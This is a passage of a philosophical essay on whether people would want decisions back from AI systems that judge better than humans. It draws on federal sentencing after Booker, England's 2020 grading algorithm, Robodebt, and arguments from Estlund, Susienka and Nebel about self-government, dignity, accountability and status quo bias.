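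A different majority of five, sharing only Justice Ginsburg with the first, then chose the remedy. They struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding, so judges would have to consider the range but could depart from it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the parties' proposals to keep the guidelines binding in cases without a jury problem. The defendants had asked for juries to find more of the facts, but the remedy gave judges more freedom.

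The right Booker claimed doesn't depend on who is more accurate. The judge may well have weighed the evidence about the extra 566 grams better than a jury would have. The Sixth Amendment gives the question to the jury anyway, which makes it one of the oldest reserved decisions in American law. But it reserves the decision for jurors over judges, who are also human, so it is little evidence of how people would feel about a machine deciding.

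Judges have liked the advisory guidelines. *Booker Rules* (Baron-Evans and Stith, 2012) reports a 2010 survey in which the Sentencing Commission asked district judges which system best achieved the purposes of sentencing. Of those who answered, 75 percent chose the current advisory guidelines, 14 percent chose binding guidelines with wider ranges and jury fact-finding, 8 percent chose no guidelines and 3 percent chose the old binding system. Under the advisory system, judges start with a calculated range but may sentence outside it, and by 2018 they were doing so in about half of all cases.

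The two surveys resemble the stay-put pattern, in which people favour whatever is in place. Judges showed little interest in changing the guidelines when they were binding, or in making them binding again once they were advisory. But the surveys asked different questions, and Congress had tightened the rules in between. The 2010 judges were also choosing how much power they should have, so few would be expected to choose less.

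### Did sentences get better?

Researchers can measure well how much a criminal sentence depends on the judge, because many courthouses assign cases at random. Over hundreds of cases, each judge should see a similar mix of crimes and offenders, so lasting differences in their average sentences come from the judges themselves.

Two early studies, one by Hofer and colleagues and the other by James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith, who also wrote *Fear of Judging* with Cabranes, used this to compare sentencing before and under the binding guidelines. Yang later used data on more than 600,000 defendants to compare the end of the binding period with the years after the Supreme Court loosened the rules.

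| Measure of the judge's influence | Before the guidelines | Binding guidelines | Advisory guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected difference between judges (Anderson, Stith and Kling) | 17 percent, or 4.9 months | 11 percent, or 3.9 months | not covered |
| Share of the variation in sentences that the judge accounts for (Hofer and colleagues) | 2.32 percent | 1.24 percent | not covered |
| Extra time from a judge one standard deviation harsher than average (Yang) | not covered | 2.6 months | 5.3 months |

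Differences between judges shrank when the rules became binding and grew when they became advisory. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average is harsher than roughly five out of six colleagues, and a defendant who happened to draw such a judge after 2007 could expect to spend about five extra months in prison. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges in 30 cities with their local average and found that the average spread rose from 18.2 in the first years after *Booker* to 27.6 in the most recent period. The Commission's later study, *Inter-District Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices*, found that differences between districts also increased after the ruling and persisted.

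In the published version of *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, Yang (2014) found signs that prosecutors consider which judge has the case when deciding whether to bring charges with a mandatory minimum sentence. If so, some of the difference between two judges' sentences comes from prosecutors' charging decisions, and rules that bind only judges would not remove that part.

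The evidence on race is more disputed. The Sentencing Commission reported in 2010 that the gap between the sentences of otherwise similar black and white men had grown from 5.5 to 23.3 percent, and later revised the second figure to 19.5 percent. Starr and Rehavi, in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, object that the Commission compared defendants with the same guideline range. That range already depends on what prosecutors chose to charge, so the comparison leaves out any earlier unfairness. Starr and Rehavi followed cases from arrest onwards and found no increase in the gap after *Booker*. In non-drug cases, they found an unexplained difference of about 10 percent, and prosecutors' initial charging decisions could account for between half and all of it. Their method is best at detecting a sudden jump in the months after the ruling, and they caution that slower effects are much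 harder to trace.

Consistent sentences can still be too long or too short. The percentages in Anderson, Kling and Stith's study imply that average sentences rose from about 29 months to about 35 as the differences between judges fell. If the earlier sentences were already too long, as many critics believed, the guidelines made judges agree more closely on sentences that were too long. Congress, however, thought many of the earlier sentences had been too short. Baron-Evans and Stith argue that federal sentencing became more rational and transparent after *Booker*, but Baron-Evans works for the federal public defenders, whose clients had complained of harsh sentences, and Stith had long opposed binding guidelines.

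Some people instead responded to the ruling by asking for the rules back. Tom Feeney, a Republican congressman, complained that the Court had given the power to sentence to one judge "who is accountable to no one". The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, wanted the guidelines repaired, and William Sessions, a former chair of the Sentencing Commission, proposed making them binding again, with juries finding the facts. None of these proposals became law. So returning decisions to humans can lead people to ask for rules again, and both sides appeal to accountability. A defendant may want a human who must answer for the sentence, but federal judges hold office for life, and Congress could at least change the Commission's tables.

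### Four days of calculated grades

England's experience with automated grading was much shorter. In 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated the grades each pupil would have achieved, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, built a statistical model to adjust the estimates so that national results would resemble those of earlier years. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so an excellent pupil at a school that had rarely produced top grades could have her estimated grades lowered.

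The House of Commons Education Committee warned of potential unfairness in July, as its chair, Robert Halfon, recalls on his website. In August the model lowered thousands of A-level grades, and there was an outcry. According to the UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020), the government announced four days after results day that pupils would get the grades their teachers had given them.

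Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told the committee that a better model "would not have made the outcomes significantly more acceptable", Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair* reports. He thought nothing could offset the feeling of unfairness at getting a grade without sitting an exam, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level row*. The journalist John Dickens reports that Ofqual's first choice had been to hold exams with pupils sitting apart.

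People accepted the teachers' grades even though those also came without an exam, so something other than the missing exam must have mattered. This counts against Taylor's view, which implies that pupils objected on principle and would have protested against an accurate algorithm too. One possible reason is that teachers knew their pupils, whereas the model used only their schools' records and their rank within their year. Another is that the teachers' grades were higher. Few pupils would probably have protested if the model had raised thousands of grades. Taylor also had an incentive to think that no algorithm could have succeeded, since his organisation had built the one that failed.

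The episode is poor evidence about what people want when a machine already makes the decisions, because the model never became the established method. Pupils were used to exams marked by human examiners, and the government replaced these with two unfamiliar methods, one after the other. Status quo bias would have made pupils dislike the model, just as its faults did.

It is impossible to say whether the change improved the grades, because nobody sat the exams. With teachers' grades, many pupils avoided a result that depended on their school's history. Using those grades also meant giving up the aim of keeping results in line with earlier years, which mattered to people who had already taken the exams and would compete with the class of 2020 for jobs. Taylor's main claim in a later essay about what went wrong was that "the mistakes were made by humans, not machines" (quoted in The Independent,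 2021).

### Debts that people did not owe

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt did far more damage. Software compared the income people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with tax office records, and issued repayment demands if the two didn't match. The agency recorded income by fortnight and the tax office by year, so the software spread each year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

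Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would divide her total earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and record an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had honestly reported no income. It would then notify her that she owed money. Anyone with irregular work could face the same false accusation, and such people are more likely than most to need benefits.

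The Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, a political party's summary that draws on the official inquiry, reports that the scheme claimed A$1.7 billion from 453,000 people over its lifetime, about A$3,750 each. At the scheme's peak in 2017, the agency was sending 20,000 notices a week without explaining how it had calculated the debts. The government had hoped to save A$1.5 billion, but after refunds and other expenses the scheme cost it A$565 million.

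In 2023 a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that "removing the human element" had been a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. In the Australian Government's *Government Response*, ministers said they wanted "humans … put back at the centre" of these services, repeating what their party had told voters before the last election.

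The commission itself asked for more limited changes, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government and a body to monitor and audit it. It also wanted officials to tell people when an automated system was deciding about them and how to challenge the result, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* explains. These measures all assume that automated decisions will continue. The commission had also found that the system was "extremely rigid" and kept applying its rules until a person changed them. That complaint might not apply to a more flexible system.

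Having a person handle every case would not necessarily have prevented the harm either. A caseworker could have phoned the woman in the example and asked for her payslips. But if managers had told the caseworker to use the yearly average, she would have sent out the same false debts more slowly. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, conclude that the best protection is a strong culture of ethics and accountability within institutions. On that view, the most important human role is to check that a rule is lawful and accurate before anyone applies it, in this case 453,000 times.

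Ending the scheme clearly helped people who had never owed anything. The wider return of decisions to humans is less certain. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and said it would consider the new legal framework and audit agency. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complains that nothing has changed. Its author says that in newer systems even a successful review can only send the case back for another assessment, after which the software decides again.

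### What people were asking for

Most demands in these cases were about bad results. People who owed nothing wanted the accusation withdrawn, pupils wanted the grades their teachers thought they deserved, and defence lawyers wanted shorter sentences for their clients. These demands show that people notice when automation fails, which critics of reserved decisions have never denied.

People less often asked for humans back on principle. Taylor attributed such a demand to English pupils, but the pupils' acceptance of their teachers' grades counts against him. Booker made a claim of principle, but it concerned juries and judges. The remaining examples are people such as Stith and Cabranes, who thought that only a person should punish another person.

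Stith's case is particularly useful because she helped to produce some of the evidence against her own side. Her study with Anderson and Kling found that the guidelines had made sentences depend less on the judge, which was why Congress had created them. She still opposed binding guidelines in 2012. She believed that they made sentences worse in other ways, so she wasn't choosing human judges despite thinking that the rules gave better results overall. But the guidelines' success on the measure that their supporters cared about most didn't change her mind. Her reason for preferring judges doesn't seem to have depended on which system was in place, since she held it while the guidelines were binding and kept it after they no longer were.

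Others wanted a mixed arrangement. Three-quarters of district judges preferred guidelines that they could overrule, and the royal commission wanted automation with audits and a right of challenge. A question that offers only a choice between a human and a machine would misrepresent them. The original reversal test suits them better, as it suits lenders who rely partly on credit scores. A judge who opposes both binding guidelines and the abolition of guidelines might answer that the guideline range keeps judges' sentences from varying too much, and that the freedom to depart from it lets judges deal with unforeseen cases.

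### Does "nobody would ask" survive?

The claim that nobody would ask for humans back is false as a general prediction about automated decisions. It remains untested for an AI system that people know to be better than humans, because none of these cases involved one. The sentencing guidelines came closest, but they were better at only one thing. The cases also overrepresent systems where people asked for humans back, because inquiries and newspapers concentrate on systems that caused protests. Traffic lights replaced police officers at thousands of junctions, and hardly anyone campaigns to have the officers back.

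So critics can still make a narrower claim, that few people would want humans back if a machine were clearly and measurably better at something whose purpose everyone agreed on. That covers city driving and probably most traffic control, but not sentencing, where experienced people disagreed about whether more consistent sentences were better.

These cases also give some support to the critics' suspicion about habit. Many of the judges who protested in the late 1980s had sentenced offenders before the guidelines existed and knew what they had lost. Nobody on a planet where machines had always decided would have that memory. Yang found that after *Booker*, judges who had worked under the binding guidelines stayed closer to them than judges appointed later, although both groups were now equally free to depart from them. The earlier appointees may have come to think the ranges sensible, and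 the later ones may have differed from them in other ways. But if years of following rules do make people more attached to them, the demand for human judges was probably strongest at the start, and a generation that had never known anything else would ask for human judges less often.

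## What reasons would people have to take decisions back from a better-judging AI?

People who had always lived under automated judges might ask for human ones less often than people who remembered the change, but some of them could still have good reasons to ask. Anyone who would ask, such as a worker who would campaign for human managers after twenty years of automated dismissals, isn't favoring human judgment out of habit. If she would also keep human managers in our world, she passes the swapped-incumbent version of the test, because she prefers them under either arrangement.

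Michael Sandel wants parents to be "open to the unbidden", which means accepting traits in their children that they did not choose. Bostrom and Ord grant that his view "may pass the Reversal Test", since he seems to want parents to have less control than they have now.

Someone who wants humans to keep making decisions is in Sandel's position if she would also take back some decisions that software already makes, such as automatic refusals of online credit, rather than giving up each decision once software has taken it over.

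Someone who passes the reversal test has shown only that she isn't biased towards whoever currently makes the decisions. She could still be wrong about managers, just as Sandel could be wrong about parents, so her reasons have to be sound in themselves. Writers most often cite self-government, dignity and accountability.

### Quezon's preference

Peoples under foreign rule have often demanded power back from governments that claimed to be more competent. The best-known statement of this demand comes from Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippine Senate under American rule and later became president of the Commonwealth, the self-governing stage before independence. He said he would rather have "a government run like hell by Filipinos" than one "run like heaven by Americans". Quezon (1939), in *Speech of President Quezon on Civil Liberties, December 9, 1939*, repeated the remark at a student oratory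 contest in Manila, extended it to "any foreigner", and promised to keep saying it as long as he lived.

Quezon's consistency counts against status quo bias as the reason he preferred Filipino government. *Remembering Quezon* (mlq3, 2007) cites sources that date his remark to about 1922, when an American governor-general was in charge. He still held that preference in 1939, when Filipinos had largely run the government for four years under the Commonwealth. He also had a personal interest, since he expected to lead the government he was asking for.

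Quezon is a less clear example of someone choosing worse government, because he mostly denied that Filipinos had to choose between ruling themselves badly and being ruled well. In his 1939 speech he denied that Filipino rule would be hell or that American rule could ever be heaven, and he called the Commonwealth the best government the Philippines had ever had. He recalled that a law under American rule had let landlords send indebted tenants to jail, and he doubted that the Americans had ever made Filipinos their main concern. The Harvard Crimson's *Quezon Requests Independence of the Philippines* (1927) had already reported him calling Filipinos "entirely capable of self-government".

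Critics of reserving decisions for humans can reply that colonial rulers served their own interests, while an AI system might not. A person could share all of Manuel Quezon's complaints about American rule in the Philippines and still welcome a system that had no landlords to please. The firm that owned the system might have selfish interests, but if they distorted the system's decisions, the system would no longer be the better judge that the argument assumes.

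A longer version of the remark gives a reason that doesn't depend on the rulers' motives. According to *That most famous phrase* (Manuel L. Quezon III, 2025), the sentence continued, "because no matter how bad, a Filipino government might be improved". In a 1925 interview Quezon argued that a people can master government only by practising it and learning from its mistakes. Suppose the foreign government always scores 90, while the home government starts at 50 and gains 4 points a year. The home government catches up after ten years and then pulls ahead. But if the foreign government also gains 4 points a year, the home government never catches up. Engineers keep improving AI systems, so the hope of catching up with an AI is weaker than the hope of catching up with a foreign government was.

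The remaining reason is the idea that running your own affairs is worth something even if someone else would always run them better. Coming of age is a good test of this, because most parents love their children and don't govern them for profit. Many parents also know better than an eighteen-year-old what she should study and whom she should trust with her money. The law still gives her those decisions when she turns eighteen, and she doesn't have to prove that she will choose better than they would. Her parents have been in charge for eighteen years, and nearly everyone thinks they should step aside.

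Part of the reason a daughter gets to make her own decisions when she grows up is practical, since she will outlive her parents and needs to learn. But even if her parents would live as long as she did and always be wiser, few people would think she should remain a minor for life.

Someone who comes of age gains the right to run her own life, but not her neighbour's. The comparison therefore supports a patient who wants to choose her own treatment against the advice of a better-judging AI system. It gives much less support to a rule that a human must decide who gets sacked, because a dismissed worker governs herself no more when a manager decides than when software does.

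The value of self-government also supports a nation's claim to make its own laws, but a nation could use that power to hand decisions over. Elected governments already let independent central banks set interest rates, and a parliament might vote to let an AI system hear benefits appeals. Someone who cared only about self-government would have no objection as long as the parliament could reverse its vote, though that may be difficult in practice.

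### What makes the expert the boss?

The philosopher David Estlund offers a stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on doubting the rulers' competence or motives. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which these are. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority over everyone else, meaning the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

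*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) lays out the argument for rule by experts that he opposes:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If there are such answers, the people who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

Many democrats dispute the first or second step, but Estlund disputes the third. His objection also applies when an AI system replaces the elite, because the reasoning is the same.

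Since most citizens never consented to their government, Estlund needs another source for its authority. He argues that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and he disqualifies only some views, such as those of crazy or vicious people. Even if the pope knows God's will, Estlund says, that wouldn't entitle governments to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt the pope's expertise without being disqualified.

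The quality of decisions still matters in Estlund's theory. If people wanted only fairness from democracy, they could settle elections by tossing a coin, which gives everyone the same influence at much lower cost. Estlund thinks people reject this because they expect voters to do better than a coin. He compares democracy with a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. Democracy has to be better than random and the best of the procedures that all qualified points of view could accept, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure of all. This supports the claim that advocates of reserved decisions need, which is that people can be right to turn down a more accurate ruler.

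Estlund's argument may protect her less against AI than against human experts. It relies on reasonable doubt about who the experts are, and people can easily doubt priests, economists and graduates. They would find it harder to doubt a system that had built up a record like Waymo's over decades, on a measure that everyone accepted. Estlund also objects to invidious comparisons between wiser and less wise citizens, but an AI system that decided for everybody would rank no citizen above another. And he only conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement could satisfy all qualified points of view, which a good enough record might refute. But sentencing and other moral questions have no measure that everyone accepts, so on those questions his argument is as strong against AI as against human experts.

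The economist Bryan Caplan rejected the argument even for humans. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), he replied that "because I know best" seems a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". Estlund had already accepted, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that some bosses are legitimate, and denied only that knowing best is enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

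People who suffer from worse decisions can ask voters Estlund's question about what entitles them to power over others. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote. His argument avoids the expert/boss fallacy of assuming that expertise entitles someone to power, because it relies only on incompetence as a reason to deny power. Suppose voters keep human courts after learning that an AI system would convict fewer innocent people. A man whom the system would have acquitted never chose those courts, and he can fairly ask what entitled the voters to make him bear the consequences of their preference.

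Estlund could reply with what he calls normative consent. If you owe me help and would be wrong to refuse to work under my direction while I clean my garage, then you are under my authority whether or not you agree. He thinks people would likewise be wrong to refuse consent to a jury system, since the alternative is private vengeance. This reply is much weaker when the alternative is a more accurate court run by a machine. It's hard to see why an innocent man would be wrong to refuse the jury in that case, unless other people could reasonably object to the machine.

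A different worry comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, even if they never use it. On this view, a slave with a kind owner is still unfree. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this to an AI system far more capable than any human, and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate citizens who could not effectively challenge it.

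Unlike the colonial comparison, Pettit's idea therefore explains why people might want power back from a ruler without selfish interests. It requires citizens to control the system, which they could do while letting it decide individual cases. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) doubts that such control would last, since few people would feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent.

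### Bearing the weight of a decision

An appeal to self-government does little for a defendant who wants a human judge, because human judges rule over him too. An appeal to dignity may help him more. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, published in a 2026 volume of the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that people in some situations have a right to a human decision even if an AI system would reach the same conclusions as human experts. Susienka has in mind judges and defendants, doctors and patients, and fellow citizens, whose relationships already give them duties to one another.

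Susienka's argument starts from recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's name for the respect people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. She holds that this respect requires somebody to bear "the moral weight" of a decision that could ruin or end a life. To bear it, a person must adopt the judgement as their own while appreciating what it will mean for this particular defendant or patient. Susienka thinks an AI system can't do this, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. She also objects that it reasons from statistics about many people: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me."

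She distinguishes this from the familiar worry that nobody will be to blame when a machine makes a mistake. She thinks something is missing even when the sentence is correct. She adds that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity too, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society.

Susienka's argument does not depend on who decides now. If machines had always sentenced criminals, she could use the same argument to call for giving that job to humans.

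One objection is that a correct verdict may serve dignity better than a human one. A conscientious judge might lie awake over a case and still send an innocent woman to prison for ten years. He would have borne the moral weight, but she would have lost ten years and her good name. It seems odd to tell her that an accurate machine would have shown her less respect. Susienka's main claim is about equally good decisions, and it's plausible that a human decision is better when nothing else differs. Someone who wants a human to decide even when the machine is more accurate must also argue that the respect is worth the extra mistakes.

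Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment might prefer an AI judge, and says she doesn't want to prevent them from having one. She also accepts that in some circumstances an imperfect society might reasonably decide that using AI is its best option, as long as it recognises the loss. She leaves it to public debate to decide which cases are serious enough to deserve protection.

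Her point about statistics seems overstated. Human judges also draw on what happened with earlier defendants, and doctors base a patient's chances of recovery on what happened to similar patients. A better system might also consider far more details about a person than a busy judge could. Under Cohen's rule, critics must also ask whether human judges show the respect they find missing in machines, since a magistrate who hears forty bail cases in a morning may hardly look at each defendant.

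A more serious difficulty is that her account doesn't clearly require a human to work out the decision. She says a person must endorse it for this defendant and take responsibility for it. In principle, a judge could study an AI system's recommendation, agree with it, and pass sentence in her own name. Susienka doubts that this would protect defendants, since judges would be pressured to accept the system's recommendations. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that people in this position become "moral crumple zones" and absorb the blame for systems they only partly control.

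The difficulty grows as the system improves. If the system is right more often than the judge when they disagree, and she can't tell when she is the one who is right, overruling it will lead to worse decisions on average. She can sign whatever it recommends, which makes her endorsement close to a formality, or follow her own view and make more mistakes. So anyone who wants meaningful human endorsement has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept for it.

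In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq found no general justification for such a right. He considered accuracy across the whole population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and harm to others. He proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on his article in The Regulatory Review, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to demands for AI ones. Susienka could say that people would still be owed recognition even if they stopped wanting it.

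### Someone to answer for the decision

A person who has lost her job or her liberty may want to face whoever decided it and demand an explanation. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three parts: the reasoning must be visible, the decision-maker must justify it to someone, and someone must be able to impose consequences if it was bad. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), people accept authority when it appears reasoned, authored and answerable. Without justifications people can understand, even correct decisions look arbitrary, and the result is "governance by no one".

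*State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses, is an example. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, even though the developer kept the program's workings a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and allowed the score to inform a sentence but not determine it. The program was simple enough for people to understand if the company had disclosed its workings, which a law could require. Rost is more concerned about a system whose reasoning no human could follow even with full access.

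Humans aren't always more answerable than machines, though supporters of reserved decisions tend to assume they are. Juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, and courts don't punish jurors for getting them wrong, yet many people regard the jury as the model of a legitimate decision-maker. A government can cancel a software contract more easily than it can remove a judge. People can also be held responsible for a machine's decisions. An employer that lets software sack workers can still be liable for the dismissals, and the Australian royal commission on Robodebt could ask which officials had introduced the scheme and kept it running.

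Rost replies that such checks depend on overseers who can tell whether the system is doing well. Legislators may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can see whether it met its inflation target, question its governor and refuse to reappoint him. If a system were far more capable than all its supervisors, they might be unable to judge its explanations or its results, and all the checks would weaken together. This is a strong reason to doubt claims that such a system decides better, but a weaker one where outsiders can count the results, as they can with car crashes.

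Accountability is also partly a means to better decisions. Officials who expect questions take more care, and appeals catch mistakes. But human review can also add mistakes. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical example in which most of the parents who appeal are wealthy, and human reviewers wrongly raise grades that the children deserved. A supporter who values accountability only for its effect on accuracy has no reason to prefer a human once the AI system, with all its checks in place, is more accurate.

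Some people may want a human to be accountable for the sake of those who suffer the mistakes. Someone who has spent years in prison for nothing may need a person to admit the wrong and apologise. Suppose human courts convict 100 innocent people a year, each of whom can confront a judge, while an AI system would convict 30, who could confront only the official who installed it. Those 30 would lose something real, but the other 70 would avoid prison, and few of them would choose prison for the chance to confront a judge.

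### Reasons that the test cannot reach

A supporter may answer that it is wrong for a machine to condemn a human being, whatever the results of these comparisons. Philosophers call such a view deontological, meaning that it forbids certain acts even when they would lead to better results. Bostrom and Ord write that their heuristics "cannot fully address such deontological considerations".

The original reversal test challenges only people who claim, in effect, that any change would have worse consequences. A person who objects to machine judges on principle makes no such claim, so the test doesn't apply to her. She is like someone who keeps a promise although breaking it would do slightly more good. Bostrom and Ord also set aside the possibility that an outcome is worth less because of how it came about. If outcomes can lose value in this way, a correct criminal sentence from a machine might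 be worth less than the same sentence from a human judge.

This doesn't show that Susienka's principle is true. Someone who believed that only men should be judges could hold that view whether the existing judges were men or women, and could say that he didn't care about the consequences. He would be free of status quo bias but still wrong. Refuting him takes an argument about equality, just as supporting Susienka takes an argument about what people owe one another.

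Critics can still use the test to check any claims about consequences that defenders add to the principle. For example, if a defender of human judges adds that defendants would trust automated courts less, a critic can ask whether people who had grown up with automated courts would trust them less.

The swapped-incumbent version can also cast doubt on the intuitions behind a principle. Many people feel that being sentenced by a machine would be degrading. If people who had always known machine judges did not feel this way, the feeling might come from custom. A defender of the principle can fairly reply that a person may be degraded without noticing it, like a servant who has learned to be content with his place. But she must then explain the degradation without relying on how it feels.

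### How many wrongful convictions?

Anyone can claim to hold a principle, so a critic may ask the supporter how many extra wrongful convictions or deaths she would accept to have humans decide, and whether she would give the same number if AI systems already made the decisions.

Suppose a country holds 10,000 criminal trials a year. Human courts convict 100 innocent people, and an AI system would convict 30 while catching just as many of the guilty. Keeping human courts would mean convicting 70 more innocent people a year. These figures are invented, and nobody has comparable ones for real courts.

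In a world where humans decide, the supporter says that she would keep them as long as they cost no more than 80 extra wrongful convictions a year. In a world where the AI system decides, she says that she would bring humans back only if they cost no more than 20. Her answers have these consequences:

| Extra wrongful convictions a year under human courts | Where humans decide now | Where AI decides now |
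|---|---|---|
| 15 | She keeps the humans | She brings humans back |
| 70 | She keeps the humans | She keeps the AI |
| 90 | She hands over to the AI | She keeps the AI |

She has a reason to want humans to decide that doesn't depend on who already does, because at a loss of 15 she prefers human decisions whether humans or the AI are currently in charge. But that doesn't settle the actual case, where the loss is 70 and her answer depends on who is already in charge.

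To give 10,000 defendants a human court, she would accept 80 wrongful convictions, or one for every 125 defendants, when she already has human courts, but only 20, or one for every 500, when she does not. She therefore values a human court four times as much when she already has one. If the status quo shifts her answer equally in both directions, her underlying figure is the midpoint, 50, and the shift is 30 each way. If that shift is pure bias, she should accept the AI system, because 70 wrongful convictions is more than 50. If the status quo shifts her answer more in one direction than the other, we can conclude only that her underlying figure lies between 20 and 80.

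Some supporters will refuse to say how many extra mistakes they would accept to keep decisions in human hands. A supporter who would accept none favors human decisions only when the AI system is no better, so she agrees with the critic about any system that is better. A supporter who would accept any number has to prefer human courts even if they convicted every innocent person who came before them. Hardly anyone believes that, so most people who appeal to a principle presumably have some limit in mind, even if they have never worked it out.

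It also matters who bears the risk of wrongful conviction. If 1,000 of the 10,000 defendants are innocent, each of them has a 10 percent chance of conviction in a human court and a 3 percent chance with the AI system. A supporter of human courts who isn't on trial is risking other people's liberty, and might be less willing to risk her own. One answer is to let each defendant choose, which fits Susienka's concession. But if innocent people mostly chose the AI system, asking for a human could start to look like a sign of guilt.

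A supporter who sees the purpose of the question can give the same number twice, so experimenters would again do better to ask different people about each world. Tariq and colleagues did that for admissions and loudspeakers, but they did not ask how many extra mistakes people would accept.

A supporter of human courts might also have a good reason to give two different figures. If the AI system already decides cases, a successful campaign to restore human courts would cause 70 innocent people a year to go to prison. If humans already decide, the supporter only declines to save those people. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and someone who holds that view could reasonably accept a higher figure for keeping human courts than for restoring them.

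## Can it be reasonable to leave a decision with whoever already makes it?

Some supporters of human decision-makers admit that they would change their answer if the incumbent were swapped. They want managers to go on deciding dismissals today, but if software had handled dismissals for twenty years, they would leave it in charge. They deny that this is bias, and the example with invented merit scores for humans and AI showed that the pattern alone doesn't prove bias. But they still have to explain why already being in place makes an incumbent worth keeping.

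The philosopher Jacob Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer an arrangement because it already exists, without assuming, as Bostrom and Ord do, that the tendency is a mistake. He accepts that keeping an arrangement can be reasonable because the burden of changing would outweigh the benefit, because the alternative may be uncertain, or because thinking takes effort. For example, he has only ever owned Apple computers, and since they more than satisfy him, he prefers not to find out whether a PC would be better. To save himself thought, he always cycles to a place by the same route. A legislature also has limited time and could reasonably decline to reconsider every year who hears benefits appeals, but that would not justify declining for fifty years.

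### The cost of changing over

Bostrom and Ord's example of American units of measurement shows the appeal of defending an existing arrangement by the cost of changing it. Someone who thinks going metric would cost the country more than it is worth can admit that its present units aren't the best available. That position is much easier to defend than the claim that they happen to be the best.

Bostrom and Ord are less receptive to the argument that change is disruptive when critics of enhancement use it. Cleverer children might need new school curricula, but schools rewrite curricula "for all sorts of trivial reasons". Governments could write subtler tax codes for cleverer citizens, but they wouldn't have to. Proposals to move decisions can also be compared with changes people already accept. An employer who says that moving dismissals to software would be too disruptive may have changed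 its payroll system and management structure in the last five years for smaller gains.

"The Reversal Test" mainly replies that the costs of making a change come only once, but whether a one-off cost justifies keeping the current arrangement depends on the size of the yearly gain from changing it. Suppose a benefits agency would have to spend 60 million dollars on software, retraining and redundancy pay to get better decisions worth 8 million a year. It would recover its money in seven and a half years. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent gain of 8 million a year is worth 160 million today. At that rate, a one-off cost would have to exceed twenty times the yearly gain to justify never changing.

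But the agency may have to pay for an AI system more than once. If it had to replace the system every six years at 60 million each time, each system would bring in only 48 million over its life, and the change would never pay for itself. Fast improvement in AI makes this more likely, because it shortens the useful life of whatever the agency buys. It can also tempt the agency to wait for the next version, but the same reason to wait will apply when that version arrives. The sensible rule is to stop waiting once the system available now would pay for itself before it needed replacing.

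Nebel has a thought experiment that shows whether someone really opposes a change because of the expense and disruption of making it. A genie offers the British Parliament a switch to driving on the right with no expense or disruption. The road signs reverse themselves, and drivers wake up with vivid memories of having always driven on that side. Many people would say that Parliament then has no reason to prefer the left. The same genie could let software decide dismissals from tomorrow, with every manager retrained and every tribunal familiar with the new system. A supporter of human managers who still refuses the change has some other reason, and it would be better to hear it.

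The philosopher Christian Weidemann, an early critic of the double reversal test, thinks the real practical question may be how to weigh the drawbacks of switching. He seems to be right about decisions that software already makes about as well as people. Bostrom and Ord concede that nobody could weigh every such drawback against the permanent gains. Their test can help catch an exaggerated estimate of the drawbacks but can't supply a correct one.

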